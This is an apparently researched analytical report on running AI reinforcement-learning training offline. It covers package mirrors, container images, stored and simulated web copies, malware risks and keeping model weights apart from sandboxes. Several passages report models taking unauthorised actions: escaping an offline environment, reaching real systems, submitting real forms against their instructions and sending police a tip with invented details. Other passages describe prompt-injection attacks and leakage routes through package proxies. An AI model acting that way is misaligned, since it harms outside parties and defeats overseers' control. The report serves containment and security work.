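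Repairing an environment often requires sending data out as well as bringing it in. A vendor can't fix a scoring rule without seeing the attempts that exploited it, so transcripts of the newest model's work go out before the corrected environment comes in. A few thousand transcripts would use very little of RAND's monthly cap. But they would show an outsider what the model can do and what its developer is training it for, so someone has to review each batch.

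Defenders of isolation can answer that a laboratory does not have to fix everything at once, because it can switch off a faulty task at any time without importing anything and save new material for the gap between runs. Kourabi and Patel support this when they describe website copies as a one-time purchase that developers reuse for later models. OpenAI also maintains that training does not need the internet, and it has trained frontier models in its offline world since October 1. But that policy limits what the sandboxes can reach and does not stop staff from bringing new environments into the cluster. An OpenAI engineer said that thousands of researchers build and modify environments, and they have presumably carried on. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that the same engineer thought sandboxing was harder than it sounds but still "tractable".

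The second premise therefore holds for mathematics, code with tests, simulated desktops and tasks with a fixed judge, provided the laboratory drops faulty tasks instead of repairing them. It holds for web research only if a stored copy is good enough. It fails for live services, live human graders and physical experiments. A laboratory that wants to repair and replace environments during a run needs a controlled way to import them, and must choose how often to use it. Weekly imports would open the boundary about four times in a run as long as Beam's. Waiting until the end would open it once, but any faults in the first batch could remain for up to four weeks.

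## Supplying software packages and container images

A coding task can run offline only if all the software it uses is already inside the boundary. Thousands of independent developers wrote that software, each task uses a different selection of it, and the public servers that distribute it receive new files all day. Before a laboratory disconnects its sandboxes, it has to decide what to copy, how to check the copies and how much choice of software to give the model.

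### What a coding task needs besides the code

For the invoicing program that crashes on 29 February, the task uses the code at one commit (a saved state of the project's files), the last one before the real repair. To run, the code needs an operating system, a suitable version of Python and packages from other developers, perhaps one for date arithmetic and one for writing PDF files. These packages are its direct dependencies. They need other packages, the indirect dependencies, so a program that lists six packages can easily end up with thirty. Some packages also need system libraries that the operating system doesn't include. The tests need data, such as a folder of sample invoices, and some projects download it from a web address when the tests start.

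A programmer normally gets the packages with one command. It runs an installer, which reads the project's list and downloads the packages from a public repository. Python's main repository is PyPI (the Python Package Index), and JavaScript's is npm. The same command can install different versions on different days, because most projects accept a range of versions, such as 2.0 or later, and the installer usually takes the newest one. An invoicing program from 2019 may therefore receive a 2026 package that its code can't use.

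### Building one task image

Developers who build training tasks avoid this problem by installing everything once and saving the result as a container image. For the invoicing program, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. The builder starts from a base image. In *Skywork-SWE* (2025), this contains the Ubuntu 22.04 operating system, common system tools and a Python package manager, and all the other images build on it.
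2. The builder picks a Python version. The automated procedure in *Kimi-Dev* (2025) goes by the year of the commit.
3. The installer resolves the dependencies, which means finding one set of versions that satisfies every package's requirements at once. Some installers can ignore anything published after the date of the commit.
4. The builder pins the result by writing a lock file. It lists the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency, along with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. If even one byte of a package changes later, the fingerprints no longer match and the installer rejects the file.
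5. The builder installs the packages, copies in the code and the sample invoices, and runs the tests. Missing pieces cause errors, so the builder adds them and tries again.
6. The builder checks that the tests can tell the repaired program from the broken one.
7. The builder saves the image, cuts the network and repeats the tests from the saved copy. A test that relied on a download fails at this point.

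Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, used a similar process to build the successor to SWE-rebench. They also repeated the tests three times for each task and dropped any task with inconsistent results. Their images contain each project's code and all its dependencies, so the tests can run without downloading packages.

A saved image gives every attempt the same starting files, but rebuilding it might produce a slightly different image, because build tools record details such as the time of day. A reproducible build gives a byte-for-byte identical result every time. Training doesn't require reproducible builds, but they are useful for security. A laboratory could build an image on a connected machine, rebuild it inside the boundary from the same pinned files, and compare the two fingerprints. A mismatch would suggest that someone had tampered with one of the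 builds. Doing this for tens of thousands of images would be laborious, so a laboratory might check only the few base images that the others share.

### Building images by the thousand

At scale, AI agents do most of this work. Badertdinov and colleagues had an agent work through 21,692 projects. Each project took about 25 turns and cost about 9 cents on average, for a total of roughly $1,900. Checking the individual tasks then took 583,809 builds averaging 2.7 minutes each, or about 26,400 hours of machine time. A single setup attempt succeeded for only about 20 percent of the projects. In a separate test on 103 tasks, one version of the agent succeeded 27 percent of the time with one attempt and 63 percent with ten. Common causes of failure included the wrong language version, missing system libraries, and packages in private repositories that require a password. After all the filters,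 32,079 tasks from 3,617 projects remained.

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger collection from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 807,693 tasks from more than 52,000 projects. An agent using a model trained for this work successfully built 75.9 percent of the tasks.

Building container images requires a network connection, because every attempt may download packages. But the agents that build them run on models other than the one in training, so a laboratory can keep the build system connected and import only finished images into the isolated training environment. Badertdinov and colleagues could include only software that fits in a single container, which excludes systems that need several services or an outside database. Some of the remaining tasks have descriptions that link to web pages an offline model can't open.

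### How much space the images take

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the storage that several collections need. The table adds Badertdinov and colleagues' figure for SWE-rebench V2.

| Collection | Tasks | Projects | Images | Total storage | Storage per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 | One per task | 605 GB | 1.2 GB |
| SWE-Gym | 2,400 | 11 | One per task | 6 TB | 2.5 GB |
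| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 3,617 | One per task | 29 TB | 0.9 GB |
| SWE-smith | 50,000 | 128 | Shared | 295 GB | 5.9 MB |
| SWE-Mirror | 60,000 | 40 | Shared | 100 GB | 1.6 MB |

SWE-smith and SWE-Mirror take up little space because they draw many tasks from a few projects, and those tasks can share images. A laboratory that wants more varied tasks needs more space. At SWE-rebench V2's average space per task, Alibaba's 807,693 tasks would take up about 730 TB. The true figure is probably lower, because Chen and colleagues store common base layers only once.

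Yuan and colleagues save disk space by storing only each task's code and Python packages, without a separate operating system. This cut SWE-smith from 295 GB to 13.5 GB and SWE-bench Verified from 605 GB to 89 GB. The method suits Python projects with no special system requirements. It also replaces containers with a lighter form of separation between tasks, so a laboratory worried about escape would probably prefer to keep containers and buy more storage.

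A large laboratory can afford to store even 730 TB, and RAND's monthly cap applies to data that leaves the isolated network, so it doesn't restrict these imports. A scanner would need about eight hours to read 29 TB at 1 GB a second.

Delivering the images to the servers takes more engineering. *Sandman* reports that in tests with images of 1.3 to 8.4 GB, the median sandbox took 17.4 seconds to start if the server had to fetch the image and 4.1 seconds if it already had a copy. Reflection AI therefore keeps common base images on its servers and loads the rest piece by piece as the sandbox reads it. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), loading 100 SWE-bench Verified images this way cut network traffic from 21.6 GB to 1.6 GB. But the sandboxes then depend on the image store throughout the run, so an isolated laboratory has to keep the store inside the boundary.

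### Four ways to supply the software

| Method | Security | Storage | What the model can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images built in advance | Needs no outside connection during the run; the laboratory can scan every image first | 29 TB for 32,079 varied tasks | To work with software that is already installed |
| Full mirror of a public repository | Needs no outside connection after copying, but includes any poisoned packages present at the time | About 44 TB for PyPI and perhaps 50 TB for npm | To choose and install any package that existed on the copying date |
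| Curated mirror or proxy | Exposes sandboxes to fewer unknown packages, but a proxy that fetches on demand has a live connection | Depends on the list, usually far less than a full mirror | To choose among approved packages |
| Transfer across an air gap after scanning | Removes the network link; an attacker has to get past the scan or use the people and disks that cross | The same as the images or packages it carries | The same as with the images or mirror it fills, with new software in each batch |

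A laboratory can combine these methods. It can fill an image store or a mirror by transferring files across an air gap. A laboratory with images for most tasks may still want a mirror for tasks that involve installing software.

PyPI held 736,344 packages and 8,234,245 versions in March 2026, according to piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026). A full mirror would need only about 43.6 TB, the total size given on PyPI's statistics page, and a surprising amount of that is daily test builds and other releases of Google's TensorFlow library. *How AWS Powers PyPI and the PSF* (PyPI, 2026) gives about 100 TB for the package archives in PyPI's own storage, but this probably includes deleted files and others that a mirror would not receive.

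*npm-follower* (Pinckney and Guha, 2023) describes an archive of over 35 million npm package versions that took up about 24 TB and grew by about a million versions a month. At that rate, and at the average of 730 KB a version, it would have passed 50 TB during 2026. BestHub's *Scaling npmmirror.com to 58B Downloads*, an undated account of a Chinese service that mirrors all of npm, gives a size of about 26 TB. Pinckney and Guha calculated that leaving out files over 16 MB would halve their archive and keep 99 percent of the files. But the missing 1 percent would include npm's own command-line program, which had over 890 million downloads.

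Large laboratories have reason to run mirrors even if they never isolate anything. One unit of DeepSeek's platform creates 3 million sandboxes a day. If each downloaded 50 MB from PyPI, the total would be 150 TB, or about 1.5 percent of the 10 PB PyPI sends out daily. PyPI's infrastructure costs jumped in 2026, partly because of AI agents, and it is considering limits on its heaviest users. It asks everyone to keep local copies of the packages they install.

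Curated mirrors are harder to get right because someone has to choose which packages to include. The simplest rule is to import every package that the image builds installed. The model can then install anything that the task's original developers used, but a stronger model may try to install a different package that the mirror lacks.

### Why a proxy is an outside connection

A proxy is a server between the sandboxes and a public repository. When a sandbox requests a package, the proxy first checks its own store. If the package is missing, an on-demand proxy downloads it from the public repository, keeps a copy and passes it to the sandbox. *Package manager mirroring* (2026), a survey of the tools, classes on-demand proxies as pull-through caches.

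With an on-demand proxy, sandboxes do not connect to the internet directly, but the proxy passes their requests to outside servers, so a sandbox can send out some information through its choice of requests. Anyone can publish on PyPI or npm, so an outsider can also put content where a sandbox could fetch it. The channel is narrow, but a harmful command can be very short, and a flaw in the proxy's software could open a wider route. A laboratory that wants to prevent another incident like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face should therefore treat an on-demand proxy as an internet connection.

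The developer can keep the proxy but disconnect it from the public repository before the run. It would first have an older model carry out the tasks once on a connected system while the proxy stored everything the model requested. During the run, the proxy would serve the stored packages, and requests for anything else would fail.

### Two products that use these methods

OpenAI has used both approaches in products, although a product's design doesn't show how a company trains its models. Codex is a coding agent that runs in the cloud. OpenAI's (2025) *Addendum to OpenAI o3 and o4-mini system card: Codex* explains that the system loads each container with the user's code and any dependencies and tools the user has specified, then disables internet access before the model starts work. An offline training task with a prebuilt image follows the same order. In Codex, the user does the image builder's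 job and has to know what the agent will need.

ChatGPT's containers give the model more choice. In *What we learned today about this ChatGPT "container" environment*, the software developer Willison (2026) found, by experimenting inside one, that ordinary code could not make outgoing internet requests, but the standard installers for Python and JavaScript still worked because they went through OpenAI's curated internal proxies. The container also had a separate tool for downloading files from certain public web addresses. If the proxies fetch packages on demand, this design has a limited live connection, whereas Codex, as OpenAI described it in 2025, had none.

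Both products serve users whose projects OpenAI can't predict. A laboratory chooses its own training tasks, so preparing everything in advance should be easier.

### When installing software is the task

Prebuilt images work badly for tasks that teach a model to install software, because the model has nothing to practise if the packages are already installed. *DockSmith* (2026) describes models trained to build working environments for other people's code, using a dataset of about 200,000 changes to public projects. The same skill matters in ordinary programming, where the main decision may be which of two date libraries to use.

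*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) offers a partial solution. Its tasks share nine base images with common packages for fields such as data science and security, and the model can install others while it works. A full package mirror inside the boundary would let the model install packages offline. It could then search hundreds of thousands of packages, pick the wrong one, run into a version conflict and recover. Packages released after the mirror was copied would be missing. This is probably a small loss, because a model's pre-training data are already months old when RL begins, and a model in use always has to cope with releases newer than its training.

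*SWE-World* (2026) uses a model to simulate what would happen when a command runs. This requires no packages, so its tasks can include projects that never build successfully. Its collection has 16,600 tasks from 3,763 projects. However, the model in training learns from predictions of what the software would do, so if the simulator misses a conflict between two packages, the model learns that they work together.

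### Packages that vanish

Public repositories also lose packages. Pinckney and Guha detected 335,325 deleted package versions on npm between July 2022 and May 2023, or about 1,100 a day. A lock file records only a package's name and fingerprint, so it can't restore a deleted file. The image of an old task may therefore be impossible to rebuild, even if its dependencies were recorded perfectly.

Freezing protects against this, because an image that already contains the package keeps working whatever happens on npm, as does a mirror that never deletes anything. Badertdinov and colleagues still plan to rebuild their images periodically, because outside packages and other online resources change or disappear. A laboratory that rebuilds images offline needs the original package files as well as the finished images.

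### Packages that carry malware

A drawback of keeping everything is that some deleted packages are malware. Pinckney and Guha deliberately saved deleted versions, partly so that security researchers could study the malicious ones. A training laboratory with the same policy would keep malware available to its sandboxes unless somebody removed it.

In November 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm by infecting developers' machines, stealing their login credentials and using them to publish infected versions of more packages. Panther's *A data driven analysis of the Sha1 Hulud 2.0 campaign* found 746 infected packages and 942 infected versions, published through 80 developers' accounts over about 14 hours. The security company Xygeni counted more than 830 packages. At npm's 2023 rate of about a million new versions a month, roughly 19,000 would normally appear in 14 hours, so the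 worm may have infected about one in twenty of the versions that a full mirror copied in that time.

Panther's scanner flagged the first infected package 19 minutes after its release. Pinckney and Guha's archive fetched many packages within about 30 seconds, so a mirror that fast would have stored the malware before the scanner flagged it. Xygeni reports that infected packages were automatically mirrored from npm into Maven Central, the main repository for Java. Checking fingerprints doesn't catch this kind of attack, because the copy matches the infected original exactly.

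The Python Developer Tooling Handbook describes an attacker who used a fake login site to break into an account and upload two malicious releases of num2words, a Python package that spells out numbers as words. An invoicing program that used num2words to print the amount due, for example, could have installed the malware unless it had pinned an earlier version. *PyPI in 2025* (PyPI, 2025) reports that just over half of active users had a login method that resists fake sites.

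The simplest protection is to delay new package versions. *Package manager mirroring* describes a proxy that can hold each one back for a set period. PyPI says it now removes malware within hours, so a one-week delay would probably have kept out both attacks. It would not stop a malicious package that nobody notices for months.

This kind of malware could do little inside an offline sandbox, because it could not send stolen credentials anywhere and the sandbox should not contain any that matter. The machines that build the images are more exposed, because they are online, install new packages constantly and may hold credentials for the image store. An attacker who controlled one of them could put anything into thousands of images. An isolated laboratory would therefore have to protect these machines almost as carefully as the training site.

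### Importing software in batches

Operators of classified networks and industrial control systems have worked without internet access for decades, and they still install and update software. Staff collect the files on a connected machine, check the publishers' signatures, and scan everything for malware. They then carry the files across on disks or send them through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. Other staff load them into an internal repository. The process may take weeks, but users plan around it.

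Debian, a widely used version of Linux, signs its package lists, so a recipient can detect changes without trusting the mirror. The standard tool aptly, covered in *Package manager mirroring*, can save snapshots of a mirror and switch users to a new snapshot all at once. A laboratory could use these to keep its packages fixed during a run and replace them afterwards. PyPI packages are harder to verify without trusting the mirror, because their installers rely on secure connections and fingerprints instead of signatures like Debian's.

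The reply makes a convincing case that batch imports can work. But classified networks usually run a limited set of approved programs, while an agent's training may use software from thousands of projects. At ten minutes per item, one reviewer would need about 2.7 working years to check SWE-rebench V2's 32,079 images, which is feasible for a large laboratory. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that PyPI received 3.9 million files in 2025, which would take about 325 working years to review at the same rate. A laboratory with a full mirror therefore has to rely on automatic scanning. Even where manual review is feasible, ten minutes spent on a one-gigabyte image would miss most well-hidden malware.

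A laboratory that runs a vulnerability scanner on its import machine has to vet the scanner too, because it is also software from outside. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026) lists Trivy, a popular vulnerability scanner for container images, among the victims of recent attacks.

RL has an advantage over a classified office, where people open imported software on machines that hold secrets. RL sandboxes already run code from a model that nobody fully trusts, so their designers have to assume that anything inside may be hostile. A laboratory could therefore set two standards for imports. Software for the trainers, the rollout fleet and the import machines would get the slow, strict review that RAND expects. Packages for the sandboxes would get automatic scanning and a waiting period. The lower standard is acceptable only if hostile code in a sandbox can't reach the machines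 that hold the weights.

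## Replacing the live web with stored and simulated copies

A laboratory can copy a public package repository because the repository publishes a list of its files. The web has no such list, and many of its pages are generated only on request. A laboratory that takes its sandboxes offline therefore has to drop web tasks or give the model a substitute. It can store a large collection of pages and run its own search engine over them, build working copies of particular websites, or have another model imitate a search engine.

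A model learns part of what people do on the web from each substitute. OpenAI's current reliance on these substitutes is the best evidence that they are good enough for frontier training, but there appear to be no public measurements of how well they work.

### A fixed collection of pages

Suppose a task asks in which year a small town closed its first tram line, and only a local museum's website has the answer. On the live web, the model writes a query, reads a list of titles and extracts, opens a page, and tries a better query if the page doesn't help. With a stored collection, the model takes the same steps, but the laboratory's own software responds:

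1. Before the run, a program on a connected machine downloads pages and saves each one with its address and the date.
2. Another program extracts the text and splits it into passages of a few hundred words.
3. A small model turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors, and together they form the index.
4. Staff bring the pages and the index inside the boundary.
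5. When the model in training writes a query, the small model turns that into a vector too. The search program then scores the passages against it and returns, say, the best five.
6. If the model asks for a whole page, the software fetches it from the store or returns an error if the page is missing.

The score in step 5 is often a simple sum of products:

score(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Here q is the query's vector, d is the passage's vector, and n is the length of both. A high score means the query and passage are probably about the same thing. Many search engines also count matching words, which helps with rare names such as the town's.

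The model didn't write the search results, so the trainers leave them out when they calculate the update. The update changes only the probabilities of the model's own reasoning, queries and answer.

Storage is the weakest objection to this method. At an assumed 10 KB of text a page, 100 million pages take up 1 TB. If each page is split into five passages, each indexed as a vector of 768 two-byte numbers, the index adds about 0.8 TB. Keeping the images and scripts as well, at perhaps 2 MB a page, brings the total to about 200 TB, which is less than the 730 TB estimated above for Alibaba's coding tasks.

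Missing pages cause more trouble. If a question requires n pages and the store has each one with probability c, the chance that it has all of them is cⁿ, assuming the gaps are independent. A question that needs five pages is therefore answerable 59 percent of the time with 90 percent coverage and 95 percent of the time with 99 percent coverage. An unanswerable question usually scores zero on every attempt, so it uses machine time without improving the model. Occasionally a lucky guess scores, and the update then reinforces guessing.

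To solve this problem, a developer can pick a few linked pages already in the store and write a question that needs all of them, which makes c equal to 1 for those pages. But if every question has an answer in the store, the model never learns to report that it can't find one. The developer can correct this by deleting the crucial page for some questions and rewarding the model for saying that the answer is missing.

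With a stored copy, every attempt sees the same web, so the comparison between attempts is fair. On the live web, one of 16 attempts may fail because a site went down for ten minutes, and the update would then discourage a good search. Answers also stay correct because the stored pages don't change. During a live run, the right answer to "who is the mayor?" can change.

A store also saves money. If each of the 4,096 attempts in one of Prime Intellect's training steps made ten searches, the step would need about 41,000 searches. If a commercial search service charged $5 per thousand, those would cost about $200 a step, or nearly $12,000 a day with 25-minute steps. Renting the run's 480 chips at $1.50 to $3 an hour each would cost $17,000 to $35,000 a day, so paid searches would add a third to two-thirds to the rental cost.

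### What stored pages leave out

OpenAI sells a version of this method to organisations with strict data rules. Their ChatGPT searches use pages stored by OpenAI instead of the live web. OpenAI lists the feature's gaps for customers and describes it as "not a full substitute for live web search". The causes of these gaps apply to any stored copy of the web.

| Gap in the stored web | What a model would practise less | What a laboratory could do about it |
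|---|---|---|
| Pages older than the live version | Finding current information | Tell the model that "today" is the date of the store |
| No reliable record of when a page was saved | Judging whether information is still current | Save a date with every page |
| New or rarely visited pages, and pages deep inside a site | Finding obscure facts | Download the sites around each task in full |
| Sites that block automated copying | Using those sites at all | Ask the owners for permission or buy access |
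| Pages that need a login, run scripts or differ between users | Working with accounts, maps, menus and filters | Build a working copy |

The gap in rarely visited pages probably matters most for research tasks, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent on questions about very obscure facts. A general store of web pages is least likely to contain the pages needed to answer them. A laboratory has an advantage over a product because it knows which questions it will use and can collect pages related to them.

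Out-of-date pages matter less in training than in use. A customer who asks for today's exchange rate needs the current figure, but a model in training needs to learn how to look for the rate, and it can learn that from last month's pages if the question is also dated last month. If the laboratory collects the stored pages after the pre-training data, the pages will also contain events the model doesn't know about, so the model still has to search instead of relying on memory. The laboratory could also save the same pages at several dates and hide everything later than a chosen day, so that the model practises on questions set on many different dates.

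Stored pages can also contain instructions written to mislead an AI reader, a risk OpenAI warns its customers about. In an offline sandbox, a model that followed such an instruction couldn't send anything to the attacker. The model could safely learn to ignore these instructions, as long as the scoring rule penalises following them.

### Working copies of websites

A stored page can't process an order. If the task is to return a pair of shoes to an online shop and have the refund put on a gift card, the "Return item" button on a stored page does nothing because the page isn't connected to the shop's systems.

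To run this task offline, a developer has to build a small online shop, with a web server to produce the pages and a database of invented customers, products and orders. The developer saves both as an image, and every attempt starts from a fresh copy. Inside the sandbox, the shop's web address leads to this copy. The model clicks through it as a customer would, and its clicks change the database. When the model finishes, the scoring program checks the database for exactly one return, for the right shoes, with the refund on a gift card, and confirms that every other order is unchanged.

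This check is better than any available on a live site. A laboratory can't look into a real shop's database, so it has to judge the model's work from the confirmation page, and it may never find out that the model also cancelled another order.

Copies also let the model practise the final step of a task. On real sites, developers often don't want the model to press the final button, so they tell it to stop just before. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an evaluation in which this failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. Sites differ in how many confirmation pages they have, so the model had to guess which was the last. On a copy, the model can press the button, and the scoring rule can penalise it for pressing too soon.

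A copy protects outsiders only if the model can't reach the original. An unreleased Anthropic research model had a practice copy of a government form. Either the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, and the model then submitted the real form. In an offline sandbox, the same failure would have produced an error message.

The harder objection is that a copy has no real people or institutions behind it. A real shop's staff may refuse a return, its bank may flag a refund, and a seller may answer a question rudely or not at all. Developers can program some of these responses and have another model play the seller, but the model in training then learns to deal with the seller the developers imagined, who is probably more predictable and polite than a real one.

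Fraudsters are especially hard to imitate because they keep inventing new attacks, and developers can put only the attacks they know about into a copied website. Before a limited release of its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, Anthropic tested it on four kinds of attack that hide instructions in web pages, for example in form fields that people can't see. New defences cut the attacks' success rate from 35.7 percent to zero. Anthropic still wanted real users to try the extension before a wider release, because internal testing "can't replicate the full complexity" of how people browse. This was about safety testing, but the limitation applies equally to training.

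### A model that imitates a search engine

The third substitute uses a second model in place of a search engine, so it needs no stored pages. When the model in training writes a query, the software passes it to the second model with an instruction to write what a search engine might return. The second model invents, say, five short extracts, which the first model reads before continuing. A developer can control the difficulty by asking for clear, relevant results at first and vague or misleading ones later.

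This method answers any query, however odd, and needs no collection, index or permission from website owners. It also gives a developer more control than a real search engine does. But the second model makes up the extracts. If it doesn't know that the tram line closed in 1931, it may write 1928, and the model in training then loses its reward even though it correctly reported what it read. If the developer tries to prevent this by telling the second model the answer, 1931 may turn up after almost any query, and the model in training has little reason to search well.

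When the web is imitated, the same query may also return different results on different attempts. The software can save each response and reuse it for identical queries, but models rarely phrase a query exactly the same way twice.

The imitator also takes up chips. If each search returns five extracts of 200 tokens, it generates 10,000 tokens for an attempt with ten searches. If the model in training also generates about 10,000 tokens, a small imitator that needs a tenth of the computing per token would add about 10 percent to the computing used to generate text, while one as large as the model in training would double it. Searching a stored index takes far less computing.

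A simulated search engine seems best suited to teaching a model when to search, how to phrase a query and how to use the results. It can't teach a model which websites to trust, because no real websites are involved. A laboratory could use it early in training and then move to stored pages.

### OpenAI's offline world

On October 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had removed live internet access for all its frontier models during training. In a message on X, reproduced by ETV Bharat, OpenAI said the models can still practise searching, browsing and operating applications in a stored copy of the web. In a longer blog post, OpenAI described this copy as a vast set of indexed and cached web content that models could interact with and not affect outside systems, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open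 internet*, citing TechCrunch, adds that the models also train on simulated versions of the internet.

OpenAI uses stored pages and some form of simulation. The models are allowed to communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised. It is unclear from the coverage how many pages the offline environment holds, how often OpenAI refreshes it, and whether it includes a model that imitates a search engine.

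OpenAI gave three safety reasons for the policy, which Engadget quotes: the current state of alignment research, of monitoring systems, and of the security of internet infrastructure. In other words, OpenAI can't yet be sure that its models will behave or that it will catch them when they don't, and it doubts that other people's websites could withstand them. None of these reasons implies that models learn better offline, though OpenAI could have argued this for some tasks, since real websites had failed under the load when it trained ChatGPT agent.

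OpenAI says live web access isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation". UNN notes that it is unknown how effective the offline approach will be compared with letting models use the open internet.

OpenAI had some experience to base the claim on, though probably not much. The offline world existed before the October announcement, since a model's escape from it led OpenAI to pause training on September 20. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI first cut outside connections after the Hugging Face attack in July, keeping only some links for metrics, logging and authentication. If the offline world also dates from after July, OpenAI had used it for about three months at most, with training paused for part of that time.

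OpenAI had a motive to understate the harm the restriction would do to its models, because it had just disclosed a series of incidents and wanted to show that it could train safely without falling behind. But its behaviour is better evidence than its statement. A company in a close race is unlikely to train its most important models in a way it believes will badly damage them, and no law required OpenAI to adopt this policy.

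However, OpenAI plans to keep the policy only until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and it hasn't explained what those safeguards would have to achieve. If live access added nothing to training, the company would have no reason to restore it. OpenAI probably considers the loss small enough to accept for now.

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that meeting higher security standards in its training and testing environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". This is the closest thing to an official statement of cost, but it covers all of OpenAI's security work at the time, so the share that comes from giving up the live web is unknown. It also concerns money and time rather than what the models failed to learn.

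### Anthropic's restriction on evaluations

On October 9, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published a report on what its Claude models had done on real websites and announced a narrower restriction. The restriction covers internal evaluations, the tests a company runs on its own models. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic extended its limits on live web access across these evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic also stopped running some public evaluations and moved others offline.

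Some news coverage blurred the difference between testing and training. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* mentions that Anthropic had begun restricting internet access "for its newest models", so a reader could easily conclude that both companies had taken training offline. Anthropic's October step didn't establish whether its models have live access during training.

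Anthropic announced different changes for training. It is removing or repairing environments that reward a model for working around the limits on its tools. It is also extending its alignment training, which teaches models to behave as their developers intend, from coding to web search and computer use. Its staff are reviewing records from training environments as well as from tests, so more restrictions could follow.

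Evaluations had already caused more serious trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described three incidents, first reported on July 30, in which models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment had let them reach the internet. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. A stored copy of the web, if it suited the institute's test, would have removed the reason to give the model internet access, but it would not have prevented a misconfiguration like the one behind the other three incidents.

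The cases in the October report were milder, but they show why a list of forbidden actions is a poor substitute for an offline environment. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a tip containing invented information about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. If the page had been a stored or simulated copy, the tip would not have reached the police. According to Search Engine Journal, the police system marked the tip as spam and nobody acted on it. Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, 72 days after it was sent, and the police department called the delay unacceptable.

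Anthropic is also working on an alternative to stored copies, filtering what the model does on the live web. Filtering keeps pages current, but the model still interacts with real people and institutions. The Tribune reports that the company has updated its web-access tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour, and that they blocked every reported case in tests. Anthropic knew about those cases before it ran the tests, so the result is weak evidence that the tools would block new kinds of unsafe behaviour. A filter also has to withstand far more pressure in training than in ordinary use, because the model makes thousands of attempts at each step and is rewarded for whatever works.

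### Measuring the loss

To measure directly how much offline training reduces performance, a laboratory could start two runs from the same checkpoint, with the same number of tasks and the same computing power, one using the live web and the other a stored copy. It would then test both models on live websites.

Small losses would be hard to detect. If each model tries 500 test tasks once and succeeds on about half, the standard error of the difference between their scores is:

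√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.032

That is 3.2 percentage points, so a real loss of 3 points would be hard to distinguish from noise. To detect a 3-point loss four times out of five at the usual 5 percent significance level, the laboratory would need about 4,400 tasks for each model, or somewhat fewer if both models tried the same tasks. Each experiment also tests only one stored collection, and a better collection might have a smaller loss.

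The main obstacle is that the comparison requires live access both to train one of the models and to test the two of them. OpenAI has removed live access from training, and Anthropic has restricted it in its own evaluations. An offline test can't replace the live one, because it would share the gaps of the offline training. A model trained without login pages or unhelpful sellers could score well on a test that also lacked them.

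A laboratory could run the experiment with a small model that can do little damage. This would show whether the basic skills transfer, but a larger model might depend more on the difficult cases that a stored web leaves out. The laboratory could also wait until it has released a model trained offline, which will then use live websites under the product's safeguards, and compare that model's failure rate with its predecessor's. Because the two models would differ in many other ways, the comparison would reveal a large loss in web skills but probably not a small one.

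## Keeping the weights apart from the sandboxes

Software packages, stored web pages and copied websites all go to the sandboxes, which don't need the weights. A laboratory can therefore put the trainers and the rollout fleet inside a tight boundary, leave the sandboxes outside it, and let only text cross. Weight synchronisation, which can move thousands of terabytes a day in a large run, then stays inside the boundary. This arrangement is the best technical reply that defenders of isolation have to the claim that training with tools can't be isolated.

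Keeping the weights apart from the sandboxes is a sound way to protect the weights from theft. The amount of text that a large fleet produces makes this difficult, though, and a model can still do harm from a sandbox that holds no weights.

### What each side may send

Everything that handles the weights goes inside the boundary: the trainers, the rollout fleet, the checkpoint storage and, in some designs, the control program. The judge model belongs there too, because it may need to read whole attempts, including the reasoning. The sandboxes, the image store, and any package mirror or stored copy of the web can stay outside.

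For the invoicing bug, a rollout machine writes some reasoning and then a command that searches the code for date functions. The gateway, a small program at the boundary, picks out the command, checks its form and length, and passes it to the sandbox for that attempt. The sandbox runs the command, and the gateway trims the output to a maximum length and sends it back. When the model submits a repair, the gateway sends it to a clean sandbox, which runs the tests and returns the results.

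| Item | May it cross? | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and other tool calls | Yes | Out to the sandboxes |
| The finished repair | Yes | Out to a clean sandbox |
| Command output, file contents, screenshots | Yes | In to the rollout fleet |
| Test results | Yes | In to the control program |
| The model's reasoning | No | Stays inside |
| Token probabilities, gradients, weights | No | Stay inside |

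Large runs already work across this kind of distance, because Reflection AI and Cursor both spread their sandboxes over several regions. If each turn took an extra tenth of a second, a 200-turn rollout would take 20 seconds longer, and Beam's median rollout takes about 12 minutes.

OpenAI's experience after July 2026 also suggests that a laboratory can change how commands run without rebuilding everything else. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed each kind of work individually. Moving everything took much longer, and a significant number of jobs involving Astra, its most capable model at the time, were still paused in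 mid-August.

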